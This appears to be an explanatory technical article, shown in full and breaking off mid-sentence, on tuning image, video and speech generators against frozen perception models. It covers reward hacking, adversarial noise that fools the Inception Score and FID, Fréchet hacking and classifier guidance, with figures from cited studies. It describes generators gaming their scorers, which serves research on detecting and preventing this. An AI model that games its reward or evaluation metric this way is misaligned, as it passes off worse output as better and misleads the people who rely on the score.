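# Optimizing Image, Video and Speech Generators Against Frozen Perception Models

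## How a perception model becomes an objective, and how it can fail

Developers of image, video and speech generators often tune them using a second neural network built for another purpose, such as an image classifier, an object detector, a speech-quality metric, or an optical-flow estimator, which estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames. They treat the second network's output as a score and adjust the generator to raise it. Sometimes the score rises while the pictures get worse. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) prompted an image generator for six turtles and rewarded it according to a captioning model's description of the result. The generator learned to earn reward by writing "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles.

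In all such cases, the *generator* produces the images, video or audio. The *scorer* is the borrowed perception model or metric, and it is *frozen*, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by its own training, do not change. The *proxy reward* is the number that developers compute from the scorer, here the match between caption and request, as a stand-in for what people want. The *reference model* is the generator before any tuning. This arrangement is popular because asking people to grade every output during training is too slow and expensive.

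*Reward hacking* means that the proxy reward rises while true quality falls. *GARDO* (2025), which presents a method for tuning image generators, defines this strictly. A proxy is hackable if some generator π that maximizes it earns less true reward on average than the reference model π_ref. In symbols, J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R), where R is the true reward and J(π, R) is the average of R for generator π. The term is often used more loosely. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, apply it whenever the score rises but visible quality does not improve with it.

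### Accuracy on natural inputs

A scorer can be very accurate on its test set and still make a poor objective. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, such as photographs or recorded telephone calls. But the network will return a score for any array of numbers of the right shape, and nearly all such arrays look like television static. Training does almost nothing to constrain the scores of inputs unlike the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) likens classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that are improbable under that data. An optimizer moves toward whatever scores high, and nothing in the proxy reward keeps it among natural inputs.

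In experiments with language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true quality rose and then fell as they optimized against a scorer's proxy reward. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs drifting out of the scorer's training distribution, where rules that held in training stop holding. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer will go on favoring length well past the point where length helps. Noise in the scorer would not by itself explain the fall. They work through the case in which the proxy reward equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed. Quality then still rises with the proxy, by an average of Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points for each extra point of proxy reward.

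More training data pushes that point back, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law for scorers that learn from M pairwise preferences and tests it on language models. Under this law, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly like the square root of log M, however hard one optimizes. On the simplest reading, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred thousand raises the maximum gain by about 12 percent. An object detector is arguably in a worse position than any of the paper's scorers, since its training data contained no preferences between outputs.

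### Adversarial and degenerate solutions

An *adversarial solution* is an output that scores high because of patterns that mean nothing, or something else, to a person. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced some of the best-known examples in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, as the scorer. They repeatedly mutated images at random and kept those that scored higher for a category. Mutating individual pixels produced images that looked like static, yet AlexNet assigned them to everyday categories with at least 99 percent confidence for 45 of the 1,000 categories. Mutating small programs that draw patterns produced images with a median confidence of 88 percent across categories, about the same as for natural photographs. These images often contained only a fragment of the object, such as a baseball's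 red stitching on a white background without the ball itself.

A *degenerate solution* satisfies the formula trivially. *VBench* (2023), a benchmark for video generators, notes that a completely static video scores 100 percent on its measures of subject consistency, background consistency and flicker. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect with warping error, the mismatch left after estimated optical flow is used to shift one frame onto the next. Edited clips had an average error of 33.20, compared with 0.03 for copies that repeated the first frame throughout.

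The two failures need different repairs. AlexNet scores the static incorrectly, and a more robust network might not. The flow estimator correctly detects no motion in the frozen clip, so there is no mismatch to penalize, and the clip would still score best with a perfect estimator. The formula has to change, for instance by adding a term that falls when motion disappears. To tell which failure produced a suspicious output, one can ask whether a flawless scorer would give it the same score. Black and colleagues report a case with no neural scorer at all. They rewarded a generator for images that make large files after JPEG compression, and it ended up producing high-frequency noise, which is what that objective rewards.

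### A linear example

Adversarial solutions are so easy to find because many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose a very simple scorer multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose these values range from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each value by 0.01 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score each time. The total increase is 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. Few people would notice the change to the image, because 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

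If a coin toss decides the direction of each move instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and its typical size is √150,528 × 0.0001, or about 0.04. Moving each value in the direction that raises the score makes the same small change nearly 400 times as effective. This ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with resolution. Even the best of 1,000 coin-toss patterns would raise the score by only about 0.13.

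Goodfellow and colleagues, who gave the general form of this argument, held that real networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Later evidence weakens that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports marked non-linearity even close to an input, and more of it in the adversarial direction than in random ones. Their method of stepping along the gradient (the list of directions in which each input value should move to change the output fastest) has held up better. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single such step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, including networks of several layers.

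### Routes of optimization

Many of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images in many small steps and teach a network to undo the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over about 50 steps. Some diffusion models do this in a compressed representation, the *latent*, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

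A scorer can act on such a generator or its outputs in several ways, which differ in what they alter and how much access to the scorer they require.

| Route | What it alters | What it needs from the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best of N | Nothing; it keeps the highest-scoring of N finished outputs | Scores |
| Guidance | The sampling steps of one output | Gradients during sampling |
| Direct pixel or latent optimization | One output, or the latent behind it | Usually gradients |
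| Reward-gradient fine-tuning | The generator's weights | Gradients, passed back through the sampling steps |
| Policy-gradient fine-tuning | The generator's weights | Scores |

Best of N is the gentlest method because every candidate comes from the unmodified generator, but it can still fail. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that a predictor of aesthetic ratings scored highly. The aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while a measure of agreement with the prompt fell from 0.71 to 0.69, a bias the paper calls verifier hacking. Even so, a separate language model graded the selected images slightly higher than the unselected ones.

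Guidance pushes each sampling step along the scorer's gradient without changing the generator's weights. Black and colleagues compared one form of it with policy-gradient fine-tuning, a reinforcement learning method that makes sampling steps more probable if they led to high scores. For the single prompt "wolf", guidance raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.63 after 20,000 queries to the scorer.

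Reward-gradient fine-tuning reached higher rewards sooner than reinforcement learning in experiments on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced the method used in those experiments, also shows that such fast optimization can lead to collapse, with one fine-tuned model producing the same high-reward image every time.

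The evidence is mixed on whether access to gradients is what makes hacking easy, a proposal from earlier work that *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions. Li and colleagues optimized one video-editing reward in three ways. Best of N left motion about the same, latent optimization cut it by 55 percent, and reward-gradient fine-tuning cut it by 61 percent, though on a selected subset of clips. On a second generator, however, fine-tuning against the same kind of reward increased motion by 19 percent. Gradients shorten the search for flaws but do not create them, and Nguyen and colleagues fooled AlexNet without using any gradients.

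### Defenses in outline

A *KL penalty* limits how far the generator drifts from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the proxy reward, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes for language models. An output that the reference model would almost never produce then needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. The divergence also roughly measures how much optimization has been applied. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a divergence of about 6 units from the reference model, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only about 10.

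*Adversarial training* changes the scorer. It perturbs each training input, within a small limit, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The result is called a *robust model*. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial inputs from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 91 percent, which is consistent with the coin-toss arithmetic. Kim and Sim consider adversarial training impractical for scorers of human preference because it needs larger models and more labeled data.

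An *ensemble* combines the scores from several scorers, or from one scorer applied to many altered copies of an output. It is meant to prevent a pattern that fools one member from fooling the whole ensemble. Ma and colleagues chose images by averaging the rankings of three scorers, and their separate grader rated these images above those chosen by any single scorer. An ensemble can still be fooled when its members share a weakness. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against one network also scored at least 99.99 percent on a second, and their static fooled AlexNet even though they averaged its confidence over ten crops of each image.

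### Detecting a hack

The proxy reward rises whether the generator is improving or exploiting the scorer's flaws, so it can't be used to detect reward hacking. That requires a *held-out judge*, which is a panel of people or a metric not used in the optimization. In the cleanest example, Gao and colleagues used one large scorer in place of human judges, trained smaller scorers on its scores, and optimized against the smaller ones. The proxy reward kept rising after the large scorer's scores began to fall, and the widening gap between the two measured the extent of the reward hacking.

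People are better judges than perception models where one can afford them. Li and colleagues showed 25 raters edited videos, each beside a copy in which every second frame was a repeat. The raters chose the version without repeats in 96 percent of votes. The composite reward under test, which combined scores for appearance and for consistency between frames, agreed with the majority of raters on only 23 percent of pairs.

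Checking a second metric is cheaper and often good enough. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on a scorer of human preference and tracked a separate aesthetic score, the aesthetic score fell within 25,000 queries for the prompt "four wolves in the park". But a metric can only catch faults it is sensitive to. Hong and colleagues collected pairs of generated images for the same prompt, one clean and one with visible defects such as duplicated limbs, and checked which image each of eight existing scorers rated higher. With ties counted as half, the scorers rated the clean image higher between 39 and 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a generator could add many extra limbs to its images with little effect on most of these scores.

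## The Inception network as judge: Inception Score and FID

For most of the past decade, researchers have ranked image generators mainly by two numbers computed with the same frozen classifier, Inception-v3. It was trained on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "container ship" and "fox squirrel", to output a probability for each category. The Inception Score is calculated from these probabilities, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from the outputs of the layer just before them. Both normally serve as held-out judges, but they become proxy rewards when someone optimizes against them. Researchers have done this by optimizing pixels directly, by optimizing the selection of finished images, and by optimizing whole generators.

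### The Inception Score

The formula is

IS = exp( E[ D_KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here x is a generated image, y is a category, and p(y|x) is the list of 1,000 probabilities that Inception-v3 outputs for x. p(y) is the average of these lists over all generated images. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E is the average over the images, and exp is the exponential function. The score is high when the network assigns most of the probability for each image to one category, and that category varies widely from image to image.

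*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) rewrites the logarithm of the score as H(y) − H(y|x), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y) is the uncertainty about an image's category before seeing the image, and H(y|x) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. H(y) is at most ln 1000 and the difference is at least zero, so the score lies between 1 and 1,000. If the network classifies every image with full confidence and the images are spread evenly over k categories, the generator scores exactly k.

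The Inception Score formula does not refer to real images, so a degenerate generator can outscore real data even when the classifier is perfect. Barratt and Sharma show this with one-dimensional data from two overlapping bell curves, centered on −1 and 1, and the best possible classifier for telling them apart. A generator that outputs only minus infinity and plus infinity gets the top score, above the true data, because those values leave no doubt about the category.

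Adversarial solutions are also easy to find with the actual Inception network. Barratt and Sharma took images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and assigned each image one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories as a target. They then changed the pixels in small steps, using the sign of the gradient to raise the target's probability. The altered images had an Inception Score of 900.15 but looked no more natural than before. Starting from random pixels, the same procedure reached 986.10. Real CIFAR-10 pictures score only about 10 or 11, and their score varies with the version of the network. The same pictures scored 9.7 with a version of Inception-v3 that was 77.2 percent accurate and 10.9 with one that was 77.7 percent accurate.

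The Inception Score's inventors warned in 2016 that optimizing it directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma add that researchers also optimize it, more slowly, whenever they use it to choose between models or decide when to stop training.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, ran a similar attack from random starting images. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a generator trained against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell its outputs from real images.) The resulting images looked like noise. At the resolution of CIFAR-10, they had an Inception Score of 94.87, compared with 11.54 for real CIFAR-10 pictures. At a typical ImageNet resolution, they scored 136.82, compared with 250.74 for real ImageNet photographs.

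### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID improves on the Inception Score by comparing generated images with real ones. Its formula is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

The subscript r stands for real images and g for generated ones. Inception-v3 represents each image as 2,048 numbers, called *features*, in its last layer before classification. The vector μ holds the average of each feature over a set of images. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Lower values are better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 generated images.

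Alfarra and colleagues attacked FID one image at a time. For each real photograph, they started from random pixels and took 100 gradient steps to bring the image's features close to the photograph's. The resulting noise images had an FID of 9.94 against CIFAR-10 and 1.05 against ImageNet. Exact copies of the photographs would have scored zero, but generators that produce recognizable images often score worse than this noise. The researchers also raised the FID of the ImageNet photographs from 0 to 7,929 by changing each pixel by at most 0.01, which people cannot see.

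As a defense, Alfarra and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with a version made robust by adversarial training. The same invisible changes then raised the distance only to 4.5. The two networks have different feature scales, so it is fairer to compare this figure with the robust metric's response to visible damage. Light random noise raised the robust metric to 16.65. This is good evidence that invisible changes no longer give good images bad scores under the robust metric, but weaker evidence about reward hacking, in which bad images get good scores.

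### Lowering FID by choosing images

FID can be lowered even with unaltered images from an ordinary generator, as Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. They generated 250,000 face images with StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, and gave each image a weight. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize the FID of the weighted set, then drew 50,000 images at random, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

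FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. Visible flaws were roughly as common in the images with the highest weights as in those with the lowest, even though a drop that large would normally count as a breakthrough. The distance fell less when it was recomputed with features from other networks. It fell by 37 percent with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and by only 4.3 percent with CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

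The difference between those two figures points to the cause. Inception computes its category scores from its 2,048 features with a single linear layer, so the features and scores hold nearly the same information. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so a portrait activates categories that match other things in the picture, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". To score well on faces, a generator has to produce these objects about as often as they appear in the real images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of the face images affected FID most and found that they were mainly outside the face.

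A direct test of this explanation selected generated images so that each category was Inception's top prediction as often as it was for real faces. This alone cut FID by 11.3 percent and the CLIP-based distance by 0.7 percent. Matching several of the most probable categories for each image brought FID close to the level reached by the full reweighting.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet, matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces even though its faces were more distorted. People judged StyleGAN2 better, and it also scored better on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that guiding sampling with an ImageNet classifier affects FID in a similar way. They still find FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and following one model's progress, but see problems when it is used to compare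 very different architectures or training methods.

### Matching the mean and covariance

Besides its reliance on ImageNet categories, FID has a weakness that would remain with any feature network. It reduces each set of images to the mean and covariance of their features, and very different sets can share both. Suppose one feature of real images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator that gives half its images the value −1 and the other half 1 matches that mean and variance, but never produces an image near the middle of the curve. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance.

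Chen then exploited the gap with actual images. He started with 512 images of noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approximated those of 512 real ImageNet photographs. The optimized images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, better than the 58.6 that a separate set of 512 real photographs scores against the same reference. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the optimized noise and 76.0 for real pictures.

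The optimizer could adjust about 6.3 million pixel values across 512 color images of that size, but it had only about 2.1 million distinct numbers to match, the mean and covariance of 2,048 features. Nothing in the objective favored pixel settings that produced recognizable images.

The numbers depend heavily on the small sample. Two sets of photographs from the same source have a true distance of zero, so the 58.6 is almost entirely sampling error. With only 512 images, the estimated covariance of 2,048 features contains many chance patterns, which differ from one set of photographs to another. The optimized images fitted the chance patterns of the reference set, an advantage that no independent set of photographs could have. The experiment therefore doesn't show that noise would beat photographs by a similar margin in a standard test with 50,000 images.

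A larger sample reduces the error in FID, but FID still can't distinguish feature distributions that have the same mean and covariance. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 features, Chen built an artificial set of features with two clusters and the same underlying mean and covariance as the real ones. With 2,000 samples, the artificial set scored 24.5 and a second real set scored 24.3. With 25,000 samples, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99.

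Chen's alternative, ZID, compares individual pairs of images. It pools the real and generated sets and measures how similar every pair is, in three different ways. For each measure, it computes whether images within a set resemble each other more or less than they would if the labels "real" and "generated" were shuffled. Each measure yields two statistics, one that responds mainly when the generated features have shifted as a group and one that responds mainly when one set is more tightly packed than the other. The largest of the six statistics can determine the final score by itself, after a correction for having computed six.

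The noise images scored 17.2 on ZID and the held-out photographs 0.86. None of 499 random relabelings of the noise and reference images produced a score as high as 17.2. Chen treats that comparison as descriptive rather than a proper significance test, because the optimization had used the same reference set.

ZID can also indicate whether a generator's images vary too little or too much, which FID cannot. Chen reduced the variety of real features by a small and a large amount, then checked whether each metric scored the larger reduction as worse. FID ranked the two correctly in 27 of 100 trials, fewer than the 50 expected from guessing, and ZID did so in all 100. Other metrics were better at some tasks. For example, FID detected missing categories slightly more often than ZID.

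Neither result shows that ZID would be a safe training objective. Chen optimized the noise images against FID, not ZID. Alfarra and colleagues' noise images would also probably score well on ZID, because each imitates the Inception features of a real photograph and ZID is computed from those same features.

### Training generators on Fréchet distance

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) got better images by training on Fréchet distance, even though these attacks might suggest it is a poor training objective. Their method is a form of reward-gradient fine-tuning in which the proxy reward is calculated for a whole population of images rather than for each image.

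The main obstacle was size. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, and backpropagating through that many at every training step is too expensive. The method therefore generates 1,024 images per step and blends their statistics into running averages:

μ_new = β μ_old + (1 − β) μ_batch

M_new = β M_old + (1 − β) M_batch

Σ_new = M_new − μ_new μ_newᵀ

M holds the average product of each pair of features and is used to compute the covariance Σ. The constant β is 0.999, so each batch contributes a thousandth of the new average. The distance uses the running averages, but gradients flow only through the current batch. When Yang and colleagues used the batch alone, the FID of a small generator called pMF-B worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. With running averages, it fell to 0.81.

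Their larger generators reached an FID of 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against its training set, so by FID these generators are more realistic than photographs. But in a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, raters preferred real photographs even to images from the best fine-tuned generators. They did prefer the fine-tuned generators to the original versions in all three families tested. The fine-tuned generators in this study were trained on features from three networks, so the votes are not evidence for training on Inception features alone.

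#### Why a generator is harder to corrupt than loose pixels

Chen could set every pixel of every image separately, but a generator uses one set of weights for all its images, so a change that adds a useful pattern to one image alters the others too. The generator also starts out producing recognizable pictures. Yang and colleagues limited how far the weights moved at each step by using a very small learning rate, one millionth for most of their generators.

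These conditions make hacking harder without ruling it out. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate for pMF-B a hundredfold and over-optimized the Inception-based scores. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had unnatural colors and obvious artifacts. The protection seems to come largely from keeping the model close to the original generator, much as a KL penalty would.

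#### Several feature spaces at once

Yang and colleagues also trained on features from SigLIP2, which learned to match images with text, and from MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Raw distances from different networks are not comparable. The distance between real validation photographs and the training set is 0.04 with MAE and 56.87 with ConvNeXt, another image network. The loss therefore divides each distance by its current value, which it treats as a constant when computing gradients. Each network then contributes about 1 to the loss, and the same percentage improvement counts equally for each.

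The metric FDr⁶ divides a generator's distance from the training set by the distance of real validation photographs in the same feature space, then averages this ratio over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as real photographs are. The results for pMF-B show how far FID can diverge from the other measures. None of this training used CLIP, so its column is a held-out measure.

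| Features used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP2 alone more than doubled FID, although the generated objects had better structure than those from the version with the lowest FID. Yang and colleagues conclude that FID can rank generators incorrectly and is no longer informative for the best ones. They offer FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic metric but not as a replacement for human judgment, since it still compares only means and covariances.

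Averaging over six networks can also hide the problem it is meant to reveal, because the training loss used three of them. Yang and colleagues' best generator for 256×256 images has an FDr⁶ of 1.89, but its ratio is 0.35 with MAE, one of the three networks used in training, and 5.77 with CLIP, which was held out.

### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines *Fréchet hacking* as cases where the distance a generator trains on keeps improving while image quality, or the distance in other feature spaces, stalls or gets worse. It reports that between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training on Inception features, a generator called JiT-B improved its Inception ratio by 29.4 percent while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5 percent.

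They also froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, with FID as the only objective. The pattern was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. This weakens the argument from shared weights, because a generator could learn to add the same pattern to every image without treating each image separately.

Gao and colleagues blame the frozen networks, whose blind spots stay fixed throughout training. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the three frozen networks and adds a fourth, a copy of Inception that continues to learn. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in all four feature spaces and updating the fourth network to increase the distance between real and generated images in its own feature space. If the generator settles into a pattern that the fourth network misses, later updates can make the network sensitive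 to it.

The fourth network could increase the distance without learning anything about the images, because multiplying all its features by a constant c multiplies the distance by c². AdvFD prevents this by *whitening*, which shifts and rescales the features so that those of real images have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. Enlarging all the features then has almost no effect. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its images deteriorated badly.

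The fairest test uses ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which were used in training. Averaged over these three, the ratio for JiT-L, a larger version of JiT-B, was 5.46 with the frozen networks alone and 3.20 with AdvFD. For JiT-B, it fell from 8.45 to 6.03. The gains were much smaller for the pMF generators, with the ratio for the largest model falling from 2.69 to 2.50.

Two control experiments on JiT-B make it unlikely that extra computation explains the improvement. When Gao and colleagues added the fourth network but kept it frozen, the held-out ratio was 8.71, slightly worse than with three networks. When they trained with the three frozen networks for as long as AdvFD takes, the ratio was 8.63 and FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71, whereas AdvFD reached an FID of 0.79 in the same time. In these experiments, the extra copy of Inception helped only when it was trained. Even with AdvFD, JiT-L's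 images remained about three times as far from the training photographs as real validation photographs are, as measured by the three held-out networks.

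## Image classifiers that steer diffusion models

*Classifier guidance* steers a diffusion model with the gradient of an image classifier, which pushes the unfinished image toward a chosen category, such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi". *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used it to outperform the best GANs on ImageNet, measured mainly by FID. FID depends on another classifier trained on the same photographs, and this overlap soon raised doubts about what the improvement meant.

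### From Bayes' rule to a sampling step

Let x be an image and y a category. Bayes' rule gives

p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image among all images, and p(y|x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to the category. Take the logarithm of both sides, then the gradient with respect to the image. The term p(y) does not depend on x, so it disappears:

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

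A diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. It predicts the noise in an image, and the negative of that prediction, suitably scaled, is the direction in which the image becomes more probable. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the second term. A generator trained without labels can therefore produce images of a chosen category.

In practice, developers multiply the classifier's term by a scale s, which is equivalent to raising p(y|x) to the power s. Suppose two images are equally probable under the generator, and the classifier assigns "corgi" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. With s = 1, guidance favors the first image by 3 to 1. With s = 10, the ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. A large scale concentrates the output on images that the classifier classifies with high confidence, so the images are clearer but less varied.

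Sampling then works as follows:

1. The sampler starts from pure noise.
2. The diffusion model takes the current noisy image x_t and predicts a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the slightly cleaner image that comes next.
3. The classifier takes the same x_t, and backpropagation gives g, the gradient of log p(y|x_t).
4. The sampler moves the mean to μ + sΣg and draws the next image from a bell curve with that mean and covariance Σ.
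5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains, usually 250 times in Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet experiments.

The shift Σg comes from treating log p(y|x) as a straight line with slope g over one step. In one dimension, multiplying a bell curve of mean μ and variance σ² by e^(gx) gives another bell curve with the same variance and mean μ + σ²g. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

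### Classifying noisy images

At most steps the classifier must classify an image that is partly or almost entirely noise, which ordinary classifiers do badly. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on clean pictures of four kinds of sports ball. It was 99.2 percent accurate on clean pictures but only 26.65 percent on the noisy images that arise during diffusion, barely better than guessing. A second classifier, trained on noisy images, reached 64.1 percent on the noisy images, even though the noisiest have no visible structure.

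Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on ImageNet photographs to which they had added the same kinds of noise that the diffusion model removes. They froze it during sampling, but unlike most scorers that developers optimize against, it had not been trained for a different task.

Their results at 256×256 pixels depend heavily on the scale. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

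| Generator | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | No guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | No guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
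| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

With a generator trained without labels, a guidance scale of 1 produced images that the classifier rated about 50 percent likely to be corgis, the target category, but they did not look like corgis. Raising the scale to 10 increased that probability to nearly 100 percent and produced recognizable corgis, so in this case stronger optimization made the classifier's score match the images' appearance more closely.

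Raising the guidance scale did not improve the images indefinitely. With the generator trained on labels, raising it from 1 to 10 made FID worse, while the Inception Score rose to 283.92, well above the 232 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation photographs. *What does guidance do?* (2024) also tried a range of scales on the generator trained without labels and found that images looked best at a scale of 5 and showed visual oddities at higher scales.

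### The adversarial objection

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out that repeatedly following a classifier's gradient is also a way to attack it. They asked whether classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception Score, which are both computed with a classifier, simply because it is adversarial against such networks.

For this to be true, patterns that fool the guiding classifier would also have to fool Inception-v3, a different network. That is plausible, since some of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images also fooled a second network. But the Inception Score could also be higher because the objects are clearer. Clearer objects are easier to classify with confidence, so they would raise the score even if both classifiers were flawless.

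*Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2024) found evidence that many features in guided images satisfy the guiding classifier but do not carry over to other models, a problem it calls model-fitting. Images of goldfish, for example, were often strongly orange but had little other detail. The paper attributes the problem to applying guidance at every step. This evidence supports only half of the objection, because features that other networks do not respond to would waste the guidance but would not raise scores computed with Inception.

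### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans tested their suspicion by removing the classifier. In *classifier-free guidance*, one diffusion model learns to predict noise both with and without a category label, because training randomly hides the label in, say, 10 or 20 percent of cases. During sampling, the model makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε_guided = (1 + w) ε(x_t, y) − w ε(x_t)

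Here ε is the predicted noise and w sets the guidance strength. If both predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of log p(x|y) − log p(x). By Bayes' rule, that is the gradient of log p(y|x), so the formula works like guidance by a classifier implicit in the generator.

On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, classifier-free guidance showed the familiar trade-off between FID and Inception Score. Without guidance, FID was 7.27 and the Inception Score was 82. With guidance strength w = 0.3, FID fell to 2.43, better than the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model, and the Inception Score rose to 158. With w = 4, the Inception Score reached 421 but FID worsened to 21.5. Each step runs the diffusion model twice. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, the best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than with a classifier.

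The experiment shows that large gains on both metrics do not require gradients from a separate classifier. The earlier gains may still not reflect better images, because two methods can raise the same score for different reasons. Ho and Salimans add that their sampling directions cannot be a gradient-based adversarial attack on a classifier, since the outputs of an unconstrained network are generally not the gradient of any classifier. That rules out one mechanism, but images can fool a classifier without anyone computing its gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images did.

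Ho and Salimans also evaluated their images only with FID and the Inception Score, without human raters, and chose the value of w with the lowest FID as the best. They noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colors. The best evidence that classifier guidance does more than fool networks is still visual. With guidance, a generator trained without labels produced recognizable corgis.

*Generative Models* (2026) lists the main drawbacks of classifier guidance as the need to train a special classifier and the fixed list of categories. But the method kept some practical advantages. A developer can add categories by training a new classifier without changing the generator, and can put two categories in one picture by following the gradients for both at once.

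### Off-the-shelf classifiers and the predicted clean image

*Training-free guidance* tries to avoid the special classifier by giving an ordinary one something close to a clean image. At any step, the diffusion model's noise prediction can be subtracted from the noisy image to estimate the finished picture:

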